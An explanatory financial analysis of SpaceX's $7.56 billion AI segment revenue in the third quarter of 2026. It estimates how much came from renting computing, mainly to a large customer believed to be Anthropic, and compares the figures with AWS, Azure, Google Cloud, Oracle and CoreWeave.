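# SpaceX's $7.6 billion AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with other sellers of AI computing

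## How did SpaceX come to sell AI computing?

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, reported $7.56 billion in revenue from its AI division for July to September 2026, up from $813 million in the same months of 2025. Most of the money came from renting data center capacity to other AI companies.

Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put the whole company's revenue for the quarter at $14.6 billion, so AI brought in slightly more than half. The satellite internet business, mainly Starlink, brought in $5.25 billion and the space business $1.77 billion. SpaceX reports the AI division's results separately and now calls it the Super Intelligence segment; until this quarter it was the AI segment. It includes the rented computing, the Grok chatbot and the models behind it, the social network X, and the coding tool Cursor. Only the rented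 computing resembles what Amazon's cloud or a specialist such as CoreWeave sells, so the $7.6 billion somewhat overstates SpaceX's size as a seller of computing.

### From Grok's data centers to outside customers

SpaceX's AI data centers were built to train and run Grok models, not to rent out. Musk's AI company xAI started in 2023 and released the first Grok model that November. For later versions, it built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and then Colossus II in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX reported that the first cluster of Colossus took 122 days to bring online and the first cluster of Colossus II took 91. It compared these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site. The comparison favors SpaceX because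 it sets a first cluster against a complete new site, and the first Colossus cluster was installed in an existing factory. Still, the two complexes together provided about a gigawatt of computing by the spring of 2026, less than two years after the first cluster started up.

Grok's revenue fell far short of these costs. SpaceX reported that its AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, part of it from advertising on X, and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The segment also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment. Grok trailed the models of Anthropic and OpenAI in both revenue and capabilities, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

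SpaceX acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026. xAI had taken over X in March 2025. Because the same person controlled all three companies, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts to include xAI and X. The $813 million for the third quarter of 2025 is therefore revenue that xAI and X earned before SpaceX owned them. Since the 2025 and 2026 figures both include xAI and X, the acquisition explains none of the increase.

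SpaceX signed its outside customers within about ten weeks. In April it agreed to supply computing to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in fees if it dropped the option. In May it signed contracts with Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok, for $1.25 billion a month once the full capacity was running. Google followed on June 5, agreeing to pay $920 million a month starting in October 2026, after the end of the third quarter. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) described the Google agreement as SpaceX's second such deal with an AI competitor in a matter of weeks.

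SpaceX shares began trading on June 12, a week after the Google deal. The offering raised about $85.7 billion after costs. SpaceX announced in the second quarter that it would go ahead with buying Cursor, which became part of the AI segment in the third quarter.

In its prospectus, SpaceX justified renting to competitors by arguing that it had enough capacity for both Grok and its customers, and that it could later move the rented capacity back to its own projects. It was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus II at the time. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that demand for AI computing exceeds supply and a large data center can take years to build, so a company with working chips can charge a premium to customers who need them immediately. Renting also gave investors a reason to see SpaceX as more than a rocket manufacturer when it was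 seeking a valuation of about $1.8 trillion. It is unclear how much of Colossus would have stood idle without the contracts. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether renting was a one-off or would become a permanent part of the business, which matters a good deal when interpreting the third-quarter figure.

### What the customer rents

AI compute is the use of data center chips to train AI models or run them for users. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which perform many simple calculations at the same time. The seller buys them, usually from Nvidia. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX would build exclusively with Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*. The chips sit in racks with ordinary processors and storage, and a fast internal network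 connects them so that thousands can work on one job. The building must supply electricity and remove the heat.

Power is often the hardest part of a data center to obtain, so the industry measures data centers in watts as well as in chips. SpaceX publishes its "nameplate compute", the rated power draw of its installed AI hardware, whether or not it is in use. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts.

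Once the system works, the customer connects remotely, loads its own software and models, and uses the machines much as if it owned them. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data under its agreements with SpaceX. Small customers of a cloud company can rent a single GPU by the hour, but SpaceX's large customers sign what it calls a cloud services agreement, which reserves a block of capacity for a fixed monthly fee. The seller pays for nearly everything before the first fee arrives, then collects the fee for as long as the customer stays. Whether it makes money depends heavily on how long the customer stays compared with how long the chips remain useful.

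Two kinds of company dominate the sale of AI computing. A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud company, which in this report means Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. It sells storage, databases and business software as well as computing to many customers, and AI chips are one of its hundreds of products. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, mainly rents out AI chips, often in large blocks to a few buyers, and has less other business to fall back on if one of them leaves.

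The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* called SpaceX a rocket company that had become a neocloud. SpaceX resembles a neocloud in what it sells and how few customers it has. Unlike a typical neocloud, it also has a profitable satellite network and develops a model that competes with its customers' models. Google rents computing to others and has also agreed to rent some from SpaceX.

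### Reading the accounts

An example can explain a few accounting terms used in the comparison. Suppose a firm spends $500 million on a small data center and opens it on January 1. The $500 million is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on things that will last for years. The firm assumes the equipment will last five years, so it spreads the cost over that time, subtracting $100 million from profit each year. This charge, called depreciation, comes to $25 million a quarter.

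One customer signs a two-year contract at $20 million a month. By the end of March the firm has provided three months of service and earned $60 million, which is its revenue for the quarter. Electricity, staff and repairs have cost $15 million. Operating income is what remains after running costs and depreciation, but before interest and tax:

$60 million − $15 million − $25 million = $20 million.

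Many companies also publish adjusted EBITDA, a profit measure that they define themselves and that excludes depreciation, interest, tax and some other costs. This firm's would be $45 million. The firm looks profitable on either measure, although it has recovered less than a tenth of what it spent on the building and chips.

Backlog is contracted revenue that the firm has not yet earned, in this case $420 million of the original $480 million. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $20 million a month becomes $240 million. The firm could announce a run rate of $240 million in March but earn only $120 million that year if the customer got out of the contract at the end of June.

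SpaceX's managers have cited both revenue and run rates, sometimes on the same call. *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in August Musk said the company's internal projections showed $1 trillion in revenue in 2030, and stressed that he meant revenue and not a run rate. The finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that a run rate of $100 billion was within reach for December. SpaceX could meet that target with about $8.3 billion of revenue in one month. Its total third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $58 billion.

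### The jump, quarter by quarter

EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the year-earlier figure in the table, and SpaceX's second-quarter release (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is that year's total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | AI segment revenue | Change from previous quarter |
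|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $813 million | +10% |
| October–December 2025 | about $923 million | +14% |
| January–March 2026 | $818 million | −11% |
| April–June 2026 | $2,561 million | +213% |
| July–September 2026 | $7,560 million | +195% |

The segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of what it had been two quarters earlier. It then roughly tripled in each of the next two quarters.

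SpaceX's AI revenue rose by $1.74 billion from the first quarter to the second, and the company attributed $1.6 billion of its second-quarter AI revenue to the new cloud services agreements. Renting out GPUs under these agreements accounted for nearly all of the increase but only about 62% of the total, so The Next Web overstated its share in writing that the AI money came "almost entirely" from GPU rental. Advertising supplied another $367 million, and subscriptions to Grok and X also grew.

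One buyer, identified only as Customer B, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web took Customer B to be Anthropic. The amount is plausible for a customer that signed in May and paid a reduced fee while its capacity came online.

Even with the new contracts, the segment made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter, about half the first quarter's loss. Its adjusted EBITDA was positive for the first time in 2026, at $1.15 billion. SpaceX excludes depreciation ($1.89 billion) and share-based pay ($516 million) from adjusted EBITDA, and these account for nearly all of the $2.4 billion difference between the two figures. The operating loss also includes $2.18 billion of research and development, some of it for Grok, so it is a poor guide to whether renting out computing made money.

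Capital expenditure drew more attention than any of this. The AI segment spent $15.8 billion in the second quarter, about six times its revenue, and raised its nameplate compute from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts, with more under construction. The entire company spent $18.4 billion, compared with the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell more than 8% in late trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). On the call, Musk spoke of having up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and executives promised that each AI investment would pay for itself within a year. It was too early to check that promise against the second-quarter accounts, because the largest contract had been running for less than two months.

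SpaceX also announced $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from the agreements. The figure covers only the period in which neither side can cancel. It includes revenue that SpaceX had already earned, so it is not quite a backlog. The Google contract alone would bring in about $30 billion if it ran to its end in 2029. The company's backlog, for rockets and satellites as well as AI, was $47.5 billion at the end of June.

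The segment's revenue rose by another $5 billion in the third quarter, when Anthropic's full monthly fee applied from the start and Cursor joined the segment. Because revenue grew so quickly, annual figures differ widely depending on the measure used. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a run rate of about $30 billion a year, while actual revenue over the twelve months to September was just under $12 billion.

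The companies in this comparison define their quarters differently. SpaceX, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave report by calendar quarter, so their third quarter of 2026 runs from July to September. Microsoft's financial year begins in July, so it calls the same three months the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Oracle's year begins in June, so its closest quarter runs from June to August.

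## What is in the $7.6 billion?

SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) is its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the three months to September 30. SpaceX splits its Super Intelligence segment's revenue into two lines, which EconoTimes reported as $7.022 billion of "solutions and infrastructure" and $538 million of advertising. Neither line measures revenue from rented computing, so that figure can only be estimated.

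Advertising is unrelated to renting out chips, and it is easy to subtract because SpaceX reports the exact figure. Advertising revenue rose 47% from the second quarter's $367 million, but its share of the segment's revenue fell from 14% to 7% because the rest of the segment grew much faster.

Rented computing is the biggest part of the larger line, which also includes subscriptions to Grok and X, data licensing (fees for access to material such as posts on X), and Cursor's sales from the day SpaceX completed the purchase. SpaceX attributed the segment's growth mainly to new cloud services agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater adoption of Grok, but did not give an amount for each.

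SpaceX did give a figure for computing in the second quarter, when cloud services agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion. After subtracting cloud services and advertising, about $0.6 billion is left for subscriptions, data licensing and anything else. That remainder includes no sales from Cursor, which was still a separate company.

### One customer, two thirds of the segment

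For the third quarter, the best evidence is a disclosure about a single buyer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, took from the quarterly report that Customer B supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14,575 million:

0.345 × $14,575 million ≈ $5,028 million.

That is about $1.68 billion a month. Rounding in the percentage could change the quarterly amount by only about $7 million either way. SpaceX described Customer B as a buyer of computing power from its AI division, so this revenue belongs in the solutions and infrastructure line. It makes up 72% of that line and two thirds of the whole segment's revenue.

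Rented computing therefore brought in at least about $5.0 billion, whoever Customer B is. This minimum assumes that Customer B bought only computing from SpaceX. A customer of this size might also advertise on X or use Starlink, but those purchases would probably be too small to matter beside $5 billion.

The maximum comes from the reported split. Rented computing cannot exceed the $7.0 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue, and it cannot actually reach that amount, because subscriptions, data licensing and Cursor all brought in something. The gap between the minimum and the maximum is about $2.0 billion:

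$7,022 million − $5,028 million = $1,994 million.

Customer B also accounts for about 70% of the segment's growth. Its payments rose from about $1.5 billion in the second quarter to $5.0 billion in the third. The rest of the segment grew from about $1.0 billion to $2.5 billion. Advertising and the purchase of Cursor explain only part of that increase.

### Is Customer B Anthropic?

SpaceX has not named Customer B. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. On October 29, Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

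Under the terms that SpaceX published in June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month at full capacity, or $3.75 billion a quarter. Customer B paid about a third, or nearly $1.3 billion, more than that. If the June contract had remained unchanged, the difference would be a good reason to doubt that Customer B is Anthropic.

Anthropic disclosed newer terms on October 26, in the registration statement for its own stock market listing. Under several agreements signed and amended between May and October, its payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Customer B's average of $1.68 billion a month falls between the June and December fees, as it would for a customer whose capacity was still growing.

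This is a loose test, since any quarterly payment from $3.75 billion to $9.3 billion would have passed it. The lack of another candidate is better evidence. Even at the full monthly fee, Google's contract would bring in $2.76 billion a quarter, a little over half of what Customer B paid. The US government was previously SpaceX's largest customer, but SpaceX described Customer B as a customer of the AI division. No other computing customer named in the press is known to have a contract close to this size.

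Cape Fear Advisors called the connection "sound and short of certain", which seems right. No SpaceX filing since the June prospectus names Anthropic, and SpaceX has not filed the contracts. Still, Bloomberg's source, the amended terms and the absence of a plausible alternative all point to Anthropic.

The amended contract may also explain why the segment did better than analysts expected. According to Gerut, they had forecast revenue of $6.47 billion, which was $1.09 billion below the actual figure. Customer B paid about $1.28 billion more than it would have under the June terms. SpaceX announced its results six days before Anthropic filed the new terms, and analysts may have based their forecasts on the old ones. If so, Customer B's expansion was enough to account for the entire difference.

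Customer B's identity also affects what can be inferred from the revenue about demand for AI. Anthropic must earn the money for its computing from its own customers or raise it from investors. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI investment boom ultimately requires businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI products. SpaceX's revenue does not show whether they are doing so, because the company does not disclose its computing customers' industries or how much of the segment's revenue comes from outside technology. Businesses in other sectors may be paying for much of this computing indirectly by buying from Anthropic, but those sales appear in Anthropic's accounts.

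### Did Google pay anything in the third quarter?

The $7.6 billion probably doesn't include fees from Google, because under the contract those payments were due to start only in October, after the quarter ended. Readers could assume otherwise because Gerut listed Google beside Anthropic when describing the computing business behind the third-quarter figure, and Stanciuc wrote on October 29 that Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month.

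The accounts partly support this. Three months at Google's full fee would come to $2.76 billion, more than the $2.0 billion left after Customer B and advertising. Two months would come to $1.84 billion, leaving only about $150 million for subscriptions, data licensing and Cursor, when subscriptions and data licensing alone had brought in roughly $600 million the previous quarter. Google therefore cannot have paid the full fee for two months or more, unless SpaceX's other sales had fallen sharply.

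The $7.6 billion leaves room for one month of Google's fee, so the arithmetic alone does not rule Google out. The main reason to exclude it is the contract's start date. SpaceX could still have recorded a small amount early if Google used some capacity in September while SpaceX was preparing the rest. Companies record revenue when they provide a service, even if the customer pays later. No published evidence shows that this happened with Google.

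If the contract runs at its full fee from October 1, Google will add $2.76 billion to the fourth quarter, more than a third of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Counting Google in the $7.6 billion would therefore understate both the growth still to come and SpaceX's dependence on Customer B in the third quarter.

SpaceX also has smaller computing customers. ICT Business' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* included Reflection AI, a start-up that develops AI models, in its account of SpaceX's second-quarter results. In the third quarter, SpaceX reported additional cloud agreements, which it said increased the capacity it was preparing to offer outside customers. This suggests that much of the related revenue had yet to arrive.

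### Cursor: from customer to subsidiary

SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), so it owned Cursor for 48 of the quarter's 92 days. When the deal closed, SpaceX had not forecast how much revenue Cursor would contribute, and it did not give a separate amount for Cursor when it explained its third-quarter growth.

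An older figure permits a rough estimate. In June, Reuters reported that Cursor's sales to businesses had an annualized rate of about $2.6 billion. At that rate, 48 days would bring in:

$2.6 billion × 48 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.34 billion.

Cursor's true contribution could well be higher, because the $2.6 billion excludes sales to individual programmers and Cursor may have grown between June and September. At an annualized rate of $4 billion, Cursor would have brought in about $0.53 billion over the same 48 days. Either way, it was a small part of the segment's revenue, although SpaceX named it as one of the main reasons for the growth.

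SpaceX counts Cursor's sales only from August 14, so the purchase, unlike the merger with xAI, accounts for some of the increase from a year earlier. It will also raise the fourth-quarter figure, which will include Cursor for all 92 days. At Cursor's June sales rate, the extra days would add about $0.3 billion.

SpaceX allocated shares equal to about 3% of those already outstanding for Anysphere's stock and vested employee awards. The agreed value of $60 billion was about 23 times Cursor's annualized business revenue. Cursor's customers pay for a coding tool, so these sales are little evidence of SpaceX's ability to rent out chips.

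The purchase also removed an outside computing customer. In April, SpaceX had agreed to give Cursor access to large groups of GPUs because a shortage of computing had limited the models Cursor could train. Once SpaceX owned Cursor, any charge for that computing became a payment within the company. Companies remove such payments from their combined accounts because otherwise they could increase their revenue by selling things to themselves.

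Suppose Cursor paid SpaceX $50 million a month for computing and collected $200 million a month from its own customers. Before the purchase, SpaceX would record the $50 million as computing revenue. Afterward, it would record the $200 million as software revenue and no computing revenue from Cursor. SpaceX's total revenue would rise by $150 million a month, even though Cursor was using the same chips for the same work.

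The effect on computing revenue is unknown and may be small. Cursor contributed staff, data, documentation and software code to the April partnership, so it may not have paid for all the computing in cash. Any outside sale to Cursor could have lasted for only the first 44 days of the quarter. The same issue applies to Grok on a larger scale. SpaceX uses part of its capacity to train and run Grok, but the segment earns revenue from that capacity only when someone pays for Grok or a product that uses it. Computing revenue therefore understates how much computing SpaceX produces, but is still the right measure of how much SpaceX sells to others.

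### Narrowing the estimate

To help divide the remaining $2.0 billion, the table assumes that subscriptions and data licensing brought in as much as they did in the second quarter, and that Cursor's sales continued at the estimated rate reported in June.

| Part of the segment's revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer B | $5.03 billion | 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue |
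| Advertising | $0.54 billion | Reported |
| Subscriptions and data licensing | about $0.6 billion | Same as the second-quarter remainder |
| Cursor from August 14 | about $0.34 billion | 48 days at the June rate |
| Unexplained | about $1.05 billion | Remainder |
| **Total** | **$7.56 billion** | Reported |

If all of the unexplained $1.05 billion came from other computing customers, rented computing would total about $6.1 billion. That is probably too high, because SpaceX cited greater adoption of Grok as one reason for its growth. It released Grok 4.6, which it had trained jointly with Cursor, on August 12. If subscriptions and data licensing grew by 47%, as advertising did, computing brought in at most about $5.8 billion. Faster growth at Cursor would lower that maximum further.

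The estimate for rented computing is lower, at about $5.3 billion, if Customer B supplied the same share of revenue from cloud services agreements as in the second quarter, about 95%. Subscriptions and data licensing would then have brought in about $1.4 billion, more than twice as much as in the second quarter. Such an increase is possible after a new model release but seems fast, so other computing customers probably supplied a larger share of cloud services revenue than before. An estimate of $5.3 billion to $5.8 billion for rented computing fits the available evidence best. SpaceX could narrow that range considerably by publishing its revenue from cloud services agreements, as it did for the second quarter.

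The right figure also depends on which company SpaceX is compared with. A hyperscaler's cloud revenue includes software and access to AI models, so it may be fair to count Grok and Cursor when comparing SpaceX with Microsoft or Google. In that case, the $7.0 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue is a reasonable upper limit, although it includes subscriptions to X. Advertising should be left out of every comparison. When comparing SpaceX with CoreWeave, only rented computing should count, and the fair range is about $5.0 billion to $6.1 billion.

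## How large is it beside Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle?

SpaceX's whole Super Intelligence segment brought in about a sixth as much revenue as Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud business, and about a quarter as much as Google Cloud. It brought in about as much as Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, but less if you count only the computing SpaceX rents out.

| Business | Quarter | Revenue | A year earlier | Growth |
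|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | July–September 2026 | $45.98 billion | $33.0 billion | 39.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | July–September 2026 | $33.17 billion | $22.4 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | July–September 2026 | $30.71 billion | $15.2 billion | 103% |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | June–August 2026 | $7.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 121% |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence segment | July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | $0.81 billion | 830% |

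AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Amazon (2026), but Google Cloud grew far faster (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The year-earlier amounts for the three largest clouds come from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

Microsoft used to give Azure's quarterly growth only as a percentage. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the first for which the company gave Azure's revenue in dollars. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) gives the amount as $33.165 billion.

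Oracle's quarter ended on August 31, a month before the others. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* put Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue at $7.4 billion, up from the $3.3 billion Oracle reported for the same months of 2025. That is growth of about 7% a month. At that rate, Oracle's revenue for July to September may have been closer to $7.9 billion, which would be more than the $7.6 billion from SpaceX's whole AI segment.

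### What each company counts as cloud revenue

AWS rents out ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and sells storage, databases and networking. Much of this has nothing to do with AI. For example, a retailer might use AWS to run its website and keep its sales records. AWS also sells access to AI models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. During the quarter, Amazon added Grok 4.7, made by SpaceX's AI division, to Bedrock. A business that uses Grok through Bedrock therefore adds to Amazon's cloud revenue.

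Azure offers a similar range of services. Its revenue for April to June was $29.42 billion, according to the technology news site TNW (2026), under a narrower definition of Azure that Microsoft adopted when it began to report the dollar amount. Older totals may therefore not be comparable. Microsoft had announced in July that Azure's annual revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time, which *Microsoft postQ* (Kataria and Kyal, 2026) attributed partly to demand for AI.

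Microsoft also publishes two larger figures that readers could easily mistake for Azure's revenue. Its *FY27 Q1* earnings release reports revenue of $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", up 30%. Azure supplied just over half of that, and much of the rest came from subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. The release also reports $76.8 billion for a new segment called "Agents and Infra". Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue* explains that this segment combines Azure with software licenses for servers and office work. SpaceX's segment had 23% as much revenue as Azure but only 10% as much as Agents and Infra.

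Google Cloud's $30.7 billion includes revenue from Google Workspace, the paid version of Gmail, Docs and other office tools, whereas Azure's figure includes no office software. Google does not report Workspace revenue separately, so the $30.7 billion overstates its sales of computing by an unknown amount. Oracle's total cloud revenue was $11.6 billion, but the table leaves out the $4.2 billion that came from business applications such as accounting software, which Oracle reports separately.

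Oracle's infrastructure revenue is therefore the closest match among the four. SpaceX earned an estimated $5.0 billion to $6.1 billion from renting out computing, between two thirds and four fifths as much as Oracle. That was only 11% to 13% of AWS's revenue, although most of the gap comes from services that AWS has built up over two decades and SpaceX does not offer.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, drew a similar distinction on the company's earnings call, contrasting AWS with businesses "primarily hosting GPUs or renting short-term data center capacity" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Jassy was promoting AWS, and SpaceX's largest contracts reserve capacity by the month rather than the hour, but he was right that the products differ. A customer that keeps its data and applications in AWS tends to buy more services there over time, whereas one that rents a block of GPUs may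 need little else from the seller.

### How much of the revenue comes from AI?

Comparing AI revenue alone would be fairer to SpaceX, but the large cloud companies disclose much less about theirs. Microsoft has given the most useful figure. On its earnings call for January to March 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella said its "AI business" had passed an annual run rate of $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter.

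Nadella's figure is for Microsoft's AI business, not for Azure, so it may include AI software such as the Copilot assistants as well as computing. The figure is also two quarters older than SpaceX's result. If Microsoft's AI business kept growing at the same yearly rate, its run rate would have reached about $55 billion by the third quarter, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. SpaceX's $7.0 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue, which also mixes computing with AI software, would be about half that. This rough extrapolation suggests that SpaceX is much closer to Microsoft in AI revenue than the comparison with Azure implies.

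In early 2025, Microsoft reported that AI services contributed 16 percentage points of Azure's 33% growth. A year later, it attributed growth of 40% to demand "across all workloads" and gave no separate figure for AI. AI revenue has probably become harder to separate from other cloud revenue. An AI agent that searches a company's records uses GPUs to run the model, but it also uses ordinary processors, storage and a database. Microsoft could reasonably count revenue from all of these as AI revenue, or only the revenue from the GPUs.

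Amazon mostly described its AI sales in multiples. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold in a year, and the number of tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) rose nearly seventeenfold. Without a starting amount, it is hard to judge size from these multiples. Jassy called Bedrock a multibillion-dollar service, which sets only a low minimum. He also said that inference (running models for users rather than training them) made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, so his definition of AI revenue includes training and is wider than Bedrock.

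Google and Oracle also explained their growth in general terms. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) credited Google Cloud's growth to strong demand for both AI infrastructure and AI solutions. AI infrastructure is the kind of computing SpaceX sells, while AI solutions include software built on Google's models. Oracle attributed its large revenue increases to demand for cloud infrastructure for training and running AI. Oracle reports infrastructure revenue separately, so that figure is a reasonable upper limit on its sales of AI compute.

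A disclosure about Microsoft's customers allows another comparison. According to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*, Microsoft said that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue for the year to June came from outside "frontier-model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI models. The developers themselves, OpenAI presumably the largest among them, therefore supplied a little over 10%. If that share held in the third quarter, they paid Microsoft at least:

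0.10 × $63.9 billion ≈ $6.4 billion.

That is slightly more than the highest estimate for SpaceX's rented computing. The share could have changed since June, and some of the money may have paid for software. Even so, SpaceX and Microsoft appear to have sold similar amounts to leading AI developers. These sales were about a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue, while Customer B alone provided two thirds of the revenue in SpaceX's segment.

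### Who added the most revenue?

These businesses differ so much in size that the dollars of revenue each added are a more informative comparison than percentage growth. To match SpaceX's 830% growth, AWS would have had to add about $274 billion in quarterly revenue. At AWS's growth rate, SpaceX would have added only $0.3 billion.

| Business | Added over the year | Added since the previous quarter |
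|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $15.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| AWS | $13.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $10.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| SpaceX, whole segment | $6.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| SpaceX, rented computing (estimated) | $5.0–6.1 billion | $3.4–4.5 billion |

鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that AWS's run rate had risen 8.9% since the second quarter. The starting point for Google Cloud is its second-quarter revenue of $24.8 billion, reported by Moyo (2026) in *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*.

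The three largest clouds, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, each added more revenue over the year than SpaceX's AI segment. Over the latest quarter, SpaceX's segment added less than Google Cloud but more than either AWS or Azure, although each of those two was more than ten times the size of SpaceX's segment in the second quarter. Oracle added $4.1 billion over the whole year, less than SpaceX's segment added in three months.

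SpaceX's lead over AWS and Azure in added revenue is doubtful when only rented computing is counted. Cursor and advertising supplied about $0.5 billion of the segment's increase, and Grok subscriptions probably grew too. Rented computing rose from $1.6 billion by between $3.4 billion and $4.5 billion. The increases at AWS and Azure both fall within that range, so the fairest reading is a tie. That would still be remarkable for a business that signed its first outside customers in April.

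Most of the increase came from Customer B, whose payments rose by about $3.5 billion between the two quarters. That is nearly as much as the $3.8 billion AWS added from all its customers. Excluding Customer B, Cursor and advertising, SpaceX's segment added about $1.0 billion, part of which came from Grok.

Large AI developers also contribute to growth at the big clouds, so it would be unfair to remove the largest customer from SpaceX's figures alone. OpenAI has committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services, though Microsoft has not published a schedule for recognizing that revenue. Amazon announced new AWS agreements with OpenAI and Meta, among many others. None of the three largest clouds discloses how much of its quarterly growth came from its biggest customer, so the same adjustment is impossible for them. But even if a few AI developers supplied most of Azure's growth,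 Microsoft would still have about $57 billion a quarter in cloud revenue from other customers.

The timing of SpaceX's contracts also exaggerates the increase. The second quarter included less than two months of Anthropic's contract, at a reduced fee, while the third included all three months. If a customer starts paying $1 billion a month on June 1, the seller earns $1 billion in the second quarter and $3 billion in the third. Revenue triples although the customer still pays the same amount each month. AWS and Azure have contracts like this too, but they have so many customers that the start of any one contract affects their totals less.

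Only part of SpaceX's increase can have come from timing. If Customer B is Anthropic, the roughly $1.3 billion it paid above the June terms was for capacity it added after signing. SpaceX may also match its third-quarter increase in the fourth, because Google's fee is due to start and Anthropic's is still rising.

Comparing only each company's AI growth would make SpaceX look stronger. If AI supplied the same share of Azure's growth over the past year as in early 2025, it accounted for about $5.2 billion of Azure's $10.8 billion increase. SpaceX's revenue from renting out computing grew by about as much, from almost nothing. AI's share of Azure's growth has probably risen since early 2025, so Microsoft likely still added more AI revenue than SpaceX.

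Shortages affect all of these increases. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, D'Innocenzio (2026) quoted Jassy as saying that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the new capacity almost as quickly. At that pace, Amazon would install about 570,000 chips in a 92-day quarter. When customers are waiting for chips, a seller's growth depends heavily on how fast it can get new capacity working. SpaceX's increase is good evidence that it can get capacity working quickly for a very large customer, but much weaker evidence that many customers would choose SpaceX if AWS or Google had capacity to spare.

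Jassy forecast that AWS would grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. One year of 40% growth would add about $74 billion to AWS's present annual run rate of $184 billion, more than twice the SpaceX segment's run rate of about $30 billion. SpaceX would have to sign several more contracts as large as Anthropic's to add that much.

### SpaceX's share of the market

Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, credited "SpaceX/xAI" with 3% of a $168 billion worldwide market in the third quarter, according to Haranas. That made SpaceX the sixth-largest provider and put it in Synergy's top ten for the first time.

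| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 20% |
| Google | 16% | 13% |
| Oracle | 4% | 3% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | Outside the top ten |
| Anthropic | 2% | Outside the top ten |
| CoreWeave | 2% | Not given |

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2026) describes the market as rented infrastructure, tools for building software on it, private clouds that a provider runs for one customer, and generative AI services. A 3% share of that market is about $5.0 billion, or between $4.2 billion and $5.9 billion allowing for rounding, which fits the estimates for SpaceX's rented computing. The whole segment's $7.56 billion would have been 4.5% of the market, so Synergy evidently left out a substantial part of the segment's revenue, probably including the advertising on X.

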